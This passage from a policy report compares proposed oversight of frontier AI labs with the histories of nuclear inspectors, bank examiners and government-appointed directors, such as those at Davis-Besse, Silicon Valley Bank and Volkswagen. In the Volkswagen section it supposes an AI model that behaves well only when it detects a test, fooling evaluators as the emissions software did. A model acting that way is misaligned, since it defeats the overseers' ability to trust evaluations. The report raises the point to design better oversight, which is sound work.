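The closest thing to a clean test of board seats comes from Germany, where the law once required stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. A German supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers but doesn't run the company. In August 1994, the government dropped the requirement for new, smaller corporations but kept it for older ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared companies formed before and after the change.

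Board seats for workers didn't raise wages relative to those of similar workers elsewhere, and had no clear effect on profits. Companies that had to keep these seats invested more in buildings and equipment and outsourced less. The investment result surprised many economists, who had expected owners to invest less if workers had more power to claim the gains.

The worker directors held a third of the seats, far more than the single seat a government might get at a lab, but they didn't obtain higher wages for the workers they represented. They may not have pushed for them, or the shareholders' directors may have outvoted them. The higher investment suggests that the worker directors still had some influence, perhaps because regular contact helped the two sides agree on long-term plans. A government director might likewise find it easier to persuade a lab to spend more on security than to win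 a vote against a profitable release.

Worker directors are only loosely comparable to government directors. They know the company, and their colleagues can tell them when a board paper is misleading. They also share the owners' interest in the company's survival. A government director would often come from outside the company and might have to argue for something that made it less valuable. Jäger and his co-authors measured wages, investment and profits, so we can't learn from their results whether the companies became safer or whether managers told their boards less.

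No randomised trial or natural experiment appears to have measured whether a state-appointed director makes a company safer. Research on state ownership and politically connected directors mostly measures profits, investment and share prices. Profits are an unreliable measure of safety because they could fall if a director blocked a dangerous project or if the director persuaded the company to hire political allies.

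There is therefore more evidence about inspectors and auditors than about government directors. Researchers have counted what inspectors and auditors report, what companies do when these monitors leave, and what happens when they return. Nobody has comparable figures for government directors, partly because inspectors make thousands of similar visits while governments appoint few directors, and often to companies in unusual trouble. Without those figures, we should be less sure about government directors, but their absence isn't evidence that government directors fail.

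If Congress put directors on the boards of several labs, it could help researchers study their effect by choosing at random which labs got one first. Researchers could then compare how early each board received test results and how often it changed a planned release. With so few labs, they could detect only large effects, but the board papers would at least show whether managers had started to tell their directors less.

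## Case histories of nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Nuclear plants and large banks have had inspectors on site for decades, and several serious failures developed while inspectors were there. In some cases the inspectors never learned of the problem, and in others they knew about it but their agency lacked the power to force a change or chose not to.

### How the nuclear programme grew

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, posted its first inspectors at nuclear plants in a trial that began in June 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The trial ended in October 1976, the NRC's commissioners adopted the idea in 1977, and 20 inspectors took up posts in 1978. The NRC wanted to know more about conditions at the plants, check the companies' work for itself and respond faster to accidents.

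In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident at first slowed the resident inspector programme but eventually made it grow faster. The NRC had planned to have 49 inspectors on site by the end of that September but had only 40, partly because it had sent staff to deal with the accident. It then set a target of 157 by the end of the 1980 fiscal year. By 1981, every operating plant had a resident inspector.

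Going from the first 20 inspectors to full coverage therefore took about three years, even though a major accident added urgency. There are far fewer frontier labs than nuclear plants, so an AI agency could cover them with fewer people. But if it waited for an accident before recruiting, its few experts might spend the first months investigating the accident instead of training inspectors.

### From a fault to a finding

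Suppose a resident inspector learns that a backup pump has failed a test because the company put off maintenance. She first asks whether the company failed to meet a requirement or standard that it could reasonably have met. If it did, she decides whether the failure was more than minor. The company must still correct a minor violation, but the NRC doesn't normally record it as a finding.

If the failure was more than minor, the NRC estimates how much it raised the risk of an accident. It then gives the finding a colour: Green for very low significance, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. Anything worse than Green brings extra inspections, and if a plant's performance becomes unacceptable, the NRC can keep it shut. The inspector can't impose a Red finding by herself, because her manager oversees the grading.

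She has more influence over whether an issue counts as minor, which is partly a matter of judgement. The NRC's regional offices used to differ widely in how many Green findings they recorded, and the gap peaked in 2013, according to King's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). King, who runs the NRC's daily operations, reports that training in 2015 brought the regions closer together, but that the effect faded as inspectors left. The NRC has since added numerical thresholds for deciding what counts as minor. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes them as an attempt to make these decisions more objective and consistent.

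The NRC also watches its inspectors. Under its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, a resident's manager should talk to her several times a week, observe her on site at least once a year if practicable, and record every year whether she has remained objective. The NRC takes objectivity to mean showing the company neither hostility nor favouritism. Senior officials ask the company's managers for their views of the inspectors, which could expose a bully but also lets the company complain about someone who is merely thorough.

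The same manual tells managers to make sure inspectors don't track or chart minor issues. This stops an inspector from building a case against a company out of trivial faults. But a serious problem can first appear as several small ones, as one did at Davis-Besse.

### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Nuclear plants of this type add boric acid to their cooling water to help control the reaction. The acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for this purpose, still held back the high-pressure water. The workers found the cavity by chance, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

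A resident inspector couldn't have seen the damage on an ordinary morning round, because the lid is inside the containment building and people can examine it properly only when the reactor is shut down. But there were signs elsewhere. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the plant had to clean its containment air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years without needing to clean them. The deposits were reddish-brown, and the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, assumed the coolers themselves were rusting. FirstEnergy later acknowledged that its staff had recognised each problem but not what the problems meant together.

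The best chance to catch the damage came in April 2000, when the plant shut down to refuel. Plant staff showed a resident inspector the rust and boric acid on the lid, according to a caption in a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General found that the inspector did report a problem, and that NRC headquarters had failed to tell the regional offices what it required of plants after its general warnings. NRC officials conceded that their handling of the 2000 shutdown was an "institutional failure".

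Shared assumptions may also have made the rust look less alarming. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that in 1993 the industry concluded that a leak was unlikely to cause serious damage to the lid because someone would notice the leak first, and that the NRC agreed. The NRC may have agreed because it found the argument convincing, so this doesn't prove that the industry had captured the NRC. Still, if an AI regulator accepted a lab's view that one kind of test would always reveal a dangerous model, its inspectors might dismiss warning signs that appeared elsewhere.

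The NRC got another chance in 2001, after other plants found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid. It asked plants at high risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted Davis-Besse to run until its planned shutdown on 31 March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down sooner, but the agency didn't issue it. Instead, FirstEnergy agreed to stop on 16 February and take extra precautions until then.

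People still disagree about why the NRC compromised. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said senior officials had overridden their own engineers' safety concerns. Brian Sheron of the NRC replied that the staff unanimously saw no safety problem in running the plant until 16 February, according to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002). He added that the agency would have closed it immediately if it had known about the hole.

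The inspector general concluded that NRC staff had considered what an early shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. In January 2003, the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, called the inspector general's report "seriously inaccurate and misleading". He argued that the shutdown order had been a precaution and became unnecessary once the company agreed to an earlier date.

The main failure at Davis-Besse was that nobody connected the evidence of damage seen by an on-site NRC employee with the other signs. FirstEnergy made this worse by giving the NRC false information about its inspections of the lid, and in 2006 its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. In late 2001, the NRC had enough leverage to close the plant but chose to bargain, and whether it did so out of concern for the company's finances remains in dispute. Closing the plant at the end of December would have revealed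 the hole about seven weeks earlier, and investigating the rust in April 2000 could have revealed the damage almost two years earlier.

An NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Yet in 2005 the NRC revised its manual to emphasise that inspectors should not track or trend minor findings. The company is supposed to do that itself while inspectors check how well it does so, but at Davis-Besse the company had failed to see the connection.

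Three teams at a frontier lab might each see a model behave strangely and blame their own test. An inspector would need time and permission to compare the three records. If she could report only problems that were serious on their own, she might be unable to report these.

### Limits on time at one site

The NRC raised its limit on inspectors' time at one site from seven years to ten in September 2025, but it had already loosened the limit in 2024. That year, it allowed senior managers to send a resident back to the same site for another full term, even without a posting elsewhere in between, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). The office was investigating a complaint about an inspector who had served at one plant, worked for several years on matters involving its owner, and then become a resident at the owner's neighbouring plant. It found that the posting didn't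 break the rules, but that the rules were inconsistent.

According to Safford, the commissioners who raised the limit also tried to make the posts easier to fill by accepting a wider range of degrees and experience and offering residents up to three years of full-time remote work at the end of a posting. In June 2026, the NRC extended the ten-year limit to residents at plants that make nuclear fuel. AI inspectors could be even harder to replace because labs would compete for the same people, so a strict rotation rule might leave an agency choosing between keeping an inspector who has grown familiar with the lab and leaving the post vacant.

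Rotating resident inspectors also doesn't limit industry influence on officials higher up. In August 2019, NRC managers met privately with people from the nuclear industry who wanted the agency to stop a series of experiments on electrical explosions and fires. An NRC manager halted the experiments the same day. He shared their concern about the test procedures, but the NRC later ran the tests again under essentially the same procedures. The inspector general found that the undocumented conversations had influenced the decision to halt the experiments, and put the cost of the duplicated work at about $377,000.

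No resident inspector made that decision, and no limit on inspectors' postings would have prevented it. A lab's chief executive would also probably take a complaint to the head of the agency or the White House rather than to the resident inspector. Publishing a record of such meetings would help protect the agency's independence at that level.

### Less inspection in 2025 and 2026

The NRC cut baseline inspection hours after a 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, and a 2025 order from President Trump to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. The table shows how the main arrangements changed. The hours are for a typical two-reactor site, and the new figure is the old one reduced by the overall cut of 38%.

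| Feature of the programme | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline inspection hours a year | 2,012 | About 1,250 |
| Resident inspectors at each operating site | At least two | At least two |
| Longest posting at one site | 7 years | 10 years |
| Security drills with mock attackers | Led by the NRC | Led by the plant's owner by 2028, with the NRC observing |

King argues that plants have become safer while inspection hours have barely fallen. Since 2000, the annual number of events that could have led to a serious accident has dropped by about 60%. Since 2020, emergency reactor shutdowns have averaged roughly half their level in the programme's first five years. King relied mainly on measures like these because they depend little on inspectors' judgement.

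This is good evidence that plants improved, but it doesn't show how much inspection they need to stay that way. King acknowledges that nobody can work out the right number of hours from these trends. The NRC also looked at how many findings each procedure produced per hour and considered cutting the procedures that produced few. A procedure can produce few findings because the danger is small or because plants take care over what they know an inspector will check.

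The number of findings also depends on how thoroughly the NRC inspects. It reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and then rose again. An AI agency that cut its inspections because it found few problems could mistake the resulting drop in findings for proof that the cut was safe.

Residents will take over some work from specialists who travel from regional offices. Under the NRC's March 2026 decision, these specialists' team visits will be smaller or less frequent, with a revised engineering inspection every three years instead of every year. Some inspections will be done remotely. The NRC will therefore send fewer people who are new to a plant while letting residents stay longer. In the study of medical device plants, the risk of a recall seemed to fall when a different investigator visited between one investigator's inspections, so the two changes together could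 do more harm than either would alone.

Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will move from running security drills to watching owners run them. NRC observers can still see whether the guards stop the attackers, but each owner will be leading a test of its own guards. The AI equivalent would be an evaluator who watches a lab test its own model and can't choose the questions.

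Seven of the NRC's resident offices fell below 90% of their planned staffing in 2025, according to Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, although this was an improvement on earlier years. The NRC also missed its targets for completing baseline inspections and for giving residents experience at other sites. Aird blamed the government shutdown that autumn and expected both measures to recover in 2026.

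GAO's *Nuclear Power* found that the NRC as a whole lost about 500 more people than it hired between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Congress had given the agency new powers to hire people directly and pay them more. By July 2026, it had used neither power, though it had paid performance bonuses to 18 people. A law that lets an AI agency offer high salaries will achieve little if the agency is under a hiring freeze, as the NRC was in 2025.

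In September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight. The commissioners have ordered their own assessment and said they could increase inspections again if safety declined significantly. But damage like that at Davis-Besse can grow for years before it shows up in accident figures.

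### How bank examiners work

In 2014, the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest banking groups. The OCC, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. The examiners read the bank's internal risk reports, meet its managers regularly and choose a few subjects each year to study in depth.

If bank examiners find a weakness, they usually write it up as a "matter requiring attention". Senior officials review the draft, and the agency then sends the bank's board a letter with a deadline. The bank proposes a remedy and carries it out, and the examiners check that it works before they close the matter. If the bank does too little, the agency can lower the bank's confidential rating, which may restrict its expansion. The agency can then negotiate a written agreement and, as a last resort, impose a fine or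 a legal order.

Each step usually requires someone at the agency to decide that the bank has had enough time. The findings are confidential, so customers and investors can't add pressure as they might after a public NRC report.

### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) supervised several of the companies at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate what had gone wrong. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, mostly inside the New York Fed, and gave Dudley a confidential report, which a federal inquiry later made public.

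Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors and that a long search for consensus weakened their conclusions. He also found too much deference to banks. Some supervisors believed they needed to stay on good terms with bankers to get information, even though they had a legal right to it. One employee told Beim that colleagues had been captured within three weeks of starting the job.

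In Adams and Ferreira's theory, a company's directors might act this way because the chief executive can choose what to tell them. Beim's findings suggest that examiners can end up in the same position despite their stronger rights. An examiner can demand a document she knows about, but she may rely on a friendly manager to tell her which one to ask for.

The interviews took place after the crisis, when people had reason to blame the organisation for their own mistakes. They also don't show that a bolder New York Fed would have prevented the crisis. But Beim's report is unusually strong evidence about how independent the supervisors were, because its findings came mainly from the supervisors themselves. He recommended hiring experts who would speak up, and encouraging them to do so.

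Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, was one of the specialists the New York Fed hired after the crisis. She joined its team at the investment bank Goldman Sachs in late 2011, and the New York Fed fired her seven months later. In that time she secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made parts of the recordings public in 2014.

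Some of the recordings concern a deal with the Spanish bank Santander. Goldman agreed to hold some shares in Santander's Brazilian business temporarily, which helped Santander meet a capital requirement. Mike Silva, the New York Fed's senior official at Goldman, told colleagues that the deal was "legal but shady" and that he wanted to send Goldman a strong warning, but he raised it much more gently when he met Goldman's managers. Afterwards, one of his colleagues worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing similar deals in future.

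Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and asked her to change her finding, but she refused. She later sued, alleging that the New York Fed had fired her for refusing. The New York Fed denied it, and Goldman said it had a policy. A judge dismissed the case because the guidance Segarra accused Goldman of violating wasn't a law or regulation, so the ruling didn't settle who was right about the policy.

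Segarra chose when to record, and the recordings come from one team at one bank. But they capture what supervisors said at the time, which is rare. In the Santander case, the team had the information and its agency had considerable leverage over Goldman, but the team seems to have lacked enough independence to risk an unpleasant meeting. Replacing Segarra's team with a government director wouldn't obviously have helped, since a director would have had even more reason to stay on good terms with Goldman's managers.

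### JPMorgan's 2012 loss

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase traders in London lost at least $6.2 billion on complicated bets about whether companies would repay their debts. They worked for the unit that invested the bank's spare deposits. Their trades became so large that other investors nicknamed one trader the London Whale.

A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the unit had broken the bank's own risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In January, the unit adopted a new way of calculating its risk that cut the reported figure by about half. The bank left some of the unit's results out of its reports to the OCC in early 2012, and the OCC didn't ask for them. The examiners received notice of the broken limits and the new calculation but didn't investigate. They learned from the press in April how large the trades were.

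The subcommittee also described how the bank had treated the OCC before the loss. In 2010, examiners told the unit to document its investment decisions better. Its head objected strongly, and the OCC never made sure she complied. In 2011, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, briefly stopped sending the OCC daily profit and loss figures for the investment bank because he thought the agency was getting too much information.

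The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the New York Fed had identified risks in the unit's trading and planned two examinations, but never carried them out. In 2009, a separate team comparing several banks had also recommended a full examination. The New York Fed didn't discuss these concerns with the OCC as it should have. The inspector general couldn't say whether an examination would have uncovered the trades that later went wrong.

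This was mainly a failure of information, even though the 65 examiners had the right to see everything. The bank withheld some information, and the examiners didn't follow up on what they had. The OCC also failed to use its leverage in 2010, when it asked for a correction and then let the matter drop. Having two regulators made things worse if each assumed the other was watching.

JPMorgan's directors received risk reports from managers who didn't fully understand the trades, so a better summary in the board's papers probably wouldn't have solved the problem. A government director could have asked about the repeated breaches of risk limits, but only if someone had told the board about them.

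### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of its new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023, they withdrew more than $40 billion, and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next day when regulators closed the bank.

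The Federal Reserve had seen many of the bank's weaknesses. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led an internal review that described how slowly these warnings had led to action.

In late 2021, examiners raised six concerns about how the bank managed the risk of running out of cash. In August 2022, they lowered its rating for management and began preparing a formal agreement that would have required improvements. They hadn't finished it when the bank collapsed seven months later. They had also decided to issue a finding about how the bank calculated its interest rate risk, but the bank failed before they sent the letter.

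Barr concluded that the examiners hadn't fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't pushed hard enough to fix the problems they did find. Staff told his reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Barr linked this to a change in the Federal Reserve's approach after Congress loosened some banking rules in 2018. He thought the bank's own managers and directors had failed first.

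Barr favoured tighter regulation, so he had a reason to stress policies that predated his appointment. But the delays happened whether or not his interpretation is right. The examiners had incomplete information but enough leverage to act sooner, and their agency was reluctant to use that leverage. Barr attributes the reluctance to agency policy, so his account doesn't show that examiners had been trying to please the bank or win jobs there.

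The bank's position collapsed much faster than supervisors could respond under their procedures. Customers withdrew or tried to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days, while supervisors had been preparing the agreement since the previous summer. A lab could train, use and release several models in seven months. An inspector's finding would therefore need a deadline before the lab's next important decision, and an automatic consequence if the lab missed it, such as a pause in internal use.

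### Narrower bank supervision

Some bankers and officials drew a different lesson from Silicon Valley Bank's failure, arguing that examiners had spent too much time on procedures and paperwork and had buried the danger from rising interest rates in a long list of lesser complaints. Michelle Bowman, who took over Barr's supervisory role in 2025, adopted this view. In instructions the Federal Reserve published that November, she told examiners to focus on material financial risks and not to let processes and documentation distract them.

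The OCC and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, had proposed similar limits in October 2025. Under their proposal, examiners could issue a matter requiring attention only for a practice that could materially harm a bank's finances or for a violation of banking law. The Federal Reserve also planned to shrink its supervision staff in Washington from nearly 500 to about 350 by the end of 2026.

A shorter list of findings could make it harder for a bank's directors to overlook the important one. But poor procedures can be the first visible sign of a financial risk. The OCC's 2010 complaint about JPMorgan's trading unit concerned documentation, and it would have been hard to show at the time that the missing documents threatened the bank's finances. The FRONTIER Act's high threshold for a verifier's warning has the same weakness.

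### Safeguards against capture

Bank regulators' most common way to keep examiners independent is to rotate them. The Federal Reserve and the OCC have generally moved the lead examiner at a large bank after about five years, half as long as the NRC now lets a resident inspector stay. Rotation might have weakened the personal ties that Beim described, but a replacement would still have worked for the same cautious superiors. Regulators can also lose knowledge when they rotate examiners. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that, through staff changes in 2011, the New York Fed's JPMorgan team lost people who knew about the trading unit.

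Moving examiners out of the bank reduces their daily contact with the people they supervise. After the JPMorgan loss, the OCC asked a group of experienced supervisors, including several from abroad, to review its work. The group questioned whether examiners needed to be based permanently in the banks. For a frontier lab, an agency could have some inspectors talk to employees on site and others read logs from a government office. The second group could check the first group's conclusions without having daily contact with the lab's researchers.

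Regulators also examine one issue across several banks at once. The Federal Reserve has done this with stress tests, which estimate how each large bank would cope with the same hypothetical recession. A team that sees every bank's answers can spot an unusually optimistic one, and no single bank can easily win over the whole team. An AI agency could ask every lab to show how it keeps its most advanced model from leaving the company's computers, then compare the results. But nobody acted on the 2009 recommendation to examine JPMorgan's trading unit, which came from this kind of comparison.

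A 2004 federal law makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they have recently supervised. The ban covers only banks where the examiner played a leading role, so she can go straight to a competitor. This may be enough in an industry with thousands of banks. But there are only a few frontier AI labs, and an inspector could gain a reputation for leniency at one and use it to get a job at another. A ban for lab inspectors would have to cover all the labs to have much effect.

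In peer review, examiners who don't work with a bank check the conclusions of those who do. This could expose a finding that a team softened for no good reason, but only if the team kept a record of the original. The public learned about the disagreement over Segarra's finding about Goldman from her lawsuit and recordings, not because the New York Fed published its reasoning.

*Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a GAO study of the OCC, found weaknesses in how the agency documented examiners' decisions and guarded against conflicts of interest, and urged it to improve both. The GAO examined whether the OCC could prevent or detect capture, and didn't claim to have shown that banks had captured it. Record-keeping was one of the GAO's main concerns. Without a record of who changed a finding and why, a later reviewer can't easily tell whether an examiner was captured or persuaded by a good argument.

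An AI agency could keep each inspector's first draft, record every later change and the reason for it, and let her send a written dissent to an inspector general. The NRC already has a procedure for formal disagreement, and one employee used it to object to the new rules for deciding which problems are minor. The commissioners received the objection with the proposal and approved the rules anyway, but the NRC didn't publish the objection.

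## Case histories of government directors

Governments have put directors on the boards of a railway, a satellite company, a carmaker, a steelmaker and many banks. Most of these companies also had a regulator, so it is sometimes possible to tell whether the directors or the regulator found a problem first. The comparison with AI is loose, because most of the failures involved money, not physical danger.

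| Company | Government seats | Who filled them | Other official overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific, from 1864 | 5 of 20 | The President | Commissioners who inspected finished track |
| Comsat, from 1962 | 3 of 15 | The President, with the Senate's consent | The Federal Communications Commission |
| Volkswagen, during its emissions fraud | 2 of 20 | The German state of Lower Saxony | Vehicle and environmental regulators |
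| US Steel, from 2025 | 1 | The President | Workplace and environmental regulators |
| Fannie Mae, until 2004 | 5 of 18 | The President | A dedicated financial regulator |
| India's state-owned banks | Usually 2, one of them the Reserve Bank's nominee | The Indian government | The Reserve Bank |
| American banks rescued after 2008 | Up to 2 | The Treasury | Bank regulators |

### Union Pacific

In 1862, the U.S. Congress chartered the Union Pacific Railroad to build part of the first railway across North America, and lent it government bonds for each stretch of track it finished. The President appointed two of its directors. In 1864, Congress raised the number to five and gave them rights that many modern government directors lack. At least one had to sit on every committee of the board. The government directors also had to visit the line and report to the Secretary of the Interior on how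 the work was going.

The fraud began at about the same time. Leading investors in Union Pacific had gained control of a construction company called Crédit Mobilier, a connection that a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives later described. They had the railway, which depended on public loans, hire the company at inflated prices, and so moved the railway's money to themselves. Estimates of their profit range from about $13 million to more than $40 million.

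One government director, James Brooks, took part. He was a congressman whom the President had also appointed to the railway's board. The law barred him from owning stock in the railway, but he obtained shares in Crédit Mobilier far below their real value, some of them in his son-in-law's name. The House committee concluded that the company had meant the shares to influence him both as a congressman and as a government director. A newspaper exposed the scheme in 1872, three years after the line was finished. In 1873, the House censured Brooks and Oakes Ames, the congressman who had sold shares to his colleagues.

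Government inspectors weren't reliable either. Commissioners had to certify each section of track before the railway could collect its bonds, and one of them, Cornelius Wendell, demanded $25,000 to approve one. Such bribes fit Tirole's theory, because each approval was worth a lot to the company and hardly anyone was checking the commissioners.

The early objection came from an employee, the railway's chief engineer, Peter Dey. He resigned in protest in December 1864 because the first big construction contract set a price of $50,000 a mile for work he thought would cost about $30,000. An honest overseer who spoke to the engineers could have learned of the problem eight years before the public did.

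### Comsat

Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, in 1962 to run America's part of an international satellite network. The law, *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, made it a company "for profit" rather than a government agency. Telephone and telegraph companies that owned shares elected six of the 15 directors, other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three, according to the White House (1975).

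The telephone companies had a conflict of interest because they were Comsat's customers but also competed with it through their own undersea cables. Nicholas Katzenbach, who worked on the law at the Justice Department, told COMSAT History that the three public directors were meant to deal with this conflict. He said the idea had seemed good at the time, but he didn't know whether it really was.

The Act gave the public directors no duties of their own. Herman Schwartz, a law professor, examined their position in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1965. The central difficulty was whom they were supposed to serve. If they owed their loyalty to the shareholders, like the other 12 directors, it was unclear what they added. A duty to the public would also have been unclear, because the Act didn't set out what the public wanted from them or how they should report to it.

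A list of President Ford's pending nominees, held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, has three names for Comsat's board: Edward David, a former White House science adviser, Frederic Donner, a former head of General Motors, and George Meany, who led America's largest union federation. All three were able, but they had little in common except that a president had chosen them. The board met monthly, more often than most large companies' boards do now. Its papers came from the office of the corporate secretary, Jerry Breslow, who told COMSAT History that his job included taking directors' calls and supplying them with information.

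Comsat operated for decades without a scandal like Crédit Mobilier, and Lockheed Martin bought it in 2000. It is hard to point to a major decision that the public directors changed, though they may have persuaded colleagues in private. Customers did get help from the regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, which ordered Comsat to cut its prices in 1975 after a long investigation.

### Volkswagen

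Lower Saxony, where Volkswagen has its headquarters, holds a fifth of the company's votes and two of the 20 seats on its supervisory board. The state's premier usually takes one of them. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

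Stephan Weil, then premier of Lower Saxony and a member of Volkswagen's supervisory board, said he learned of the company's emissions fraud from the media in September 2015. Regulators had also missed it for years because they relied on a test that the cars' software could recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and American regulators then pressed Volkswagen until it confessed. An AI model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could fool an evaluator in the same way. To prevent that, a government director or resident inspector would need tests that the company doesn't expect and the model doesn't recognise.

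The law firm Young Conaway (2017) notes that some people blame the state's investment and board seats for the culture that led to the fraud. This link is hard to establish, particularly because American authorities later brought similar cases against Daimler and Fiat Chrysler, which had no comparable state directors.

The better evidence of co-optation comes from after the fraud came out. In October 2015, Weil's office sent Volkswagen a draft of his upcoming speech to the state parliament about the scandal, and the company suggested changes. When a newspaper reported this in 2017, Weil said that the company had checked facts and legal points and that he had kept his criticisms. Even on his account, the premier had to consider the legal interests of a company he helped to oversee before he could criticise it in public. The state also gained from Volkswagen's punishment, because the €1 billion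 fine that German prosecutors imposed in 2018 went to Lower Saxony.

The state has much more influence over jobs. Workers' representatives hold ten seats on the supervisory board, so they and the state's two directors can outvote everyone else. A special law also requires a two-thirds majority of the board to build or move a factory. In late 2024, Volkswagen gave up a plan to close German plants after a long dispute in which Weil publicly opposed the closures. Strikes and the workers' own votes probably mattered more, but managers knew they couldn't count on the state's directors to support a closure.

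Lower Saxony's directors had allies on the factory plan, and they knew about it before anyone carried it out. They had neither advantage with the emissions software. A government director at a lab would probably also have more effect on a plan that other directors already doubted than on a practice nobody had told the board about.

### US Steel and Intel

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the American government made a golden share a condition of the deal. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) reports that the share lets the President appoint one director and veto specific decisions, including closing or idling plants, moving jobs abroad, moving the headquarters and reducing promised investment. Donald Trump holds these powers while he is president, and under any other president they pass to the Treasury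 and Commerce Departments. The companies haven't published the full agreement.

The government used the threat of its veto within three months. US Steel told 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop production there in November but keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned the chief executive and told him that Trump would use the golden share to stop the plan (Paoli, 2025, *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*). The company reversed its decision within days. The White House told Transport Topics that it had blocked the plan "with the threat" of using the share, so Trump didn't have to issue a formal veto. The agreement also specifically banned idling or closing Granite City before 18 June 2027, according to S&P Global, so the company had little room to argue.

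The government's director seems to have played no part in this. US Steel named three new American directors in July, but according to Kitco's *US Steel appoints three American board directors after Nippon deal* (2025), it wasn't clear whether Trump had chosen any of them. In a letter dated 20 November, two months after the Granite City dispute, Trump (2025) formally appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the government's seat and gave the veto powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary in the same department.

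Shapiro could still be useful to the government. He is more closely tied to it than most directors in these cases, because his appointment ends if he leaves government employment. The arrangement puts one official in the boardroom, where he can hear of plans early, and gives another official the power to stop those plans. A lab's board might respond by discussing less in front of the official who attends.

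The golden share covers only the matters its drafters thought to include. In August 2025, an explosion at US Steel's coke plant in Clairton, Pennsylvania, killed two workers, but none of the vetoes listed by the Associated Press concerns plant safety. The share also doesn't stop the company from moving work to non-union plants in America, which had been one of the union's main fears, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). Likewise, if a golden share in an AI lab covered only the sale of the company and the location of its data centres, it would give the government no say over a dangerous training run.

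The effect of a veto also depends on who holds it. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor quoted in Portside, thinks the share would give workers significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president but calls it "a wild card" under one who isn't. A president who had a veto over a lab's plans and wanted faster AI development could block a pause.

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel came with fewer rights. In August 2025, the government bought about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion and became its largest shareholder, but it took no board seat, received no special right to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Lower Saxony, by contrast, has two directors at Volkswagen because a law and the company's articles give it that right, not simply because it owns many shares.

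### Fannie Mae

Fannie Mae is a company that buys mortgages from lenders, which gives them money to make more loans. Congress created it, but by the 1990s private shareholders owned it. They elected 13 of its directors, and the President appointed the other five. A regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), had examined its finances since the early 1990s. Fannie Mae therefore had both government-appointed directors and government examiners when its managers began to manipulate its accounts.

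According to Fannie Mae's regulator, OFHEO (2006), employees manipulated earnings from 1998 to 2004 to trigger bonuses for senior executives. The regulator, not the board, uncovered this through a special examination that it opened in 2003, and it published its first findings in September 2004. The Congressional Research Service's *Accounting Problems at Fannie Mae* notes that two later reports confirmed those findings, one by OFHEO and one from an investigation led by former senator Warren Rudman. The chief executive and the chief financial officer lost their jobs in December 2004. Fannie Mae later reduced its past profits by $6.3 billion and paid a $400 million penalty.

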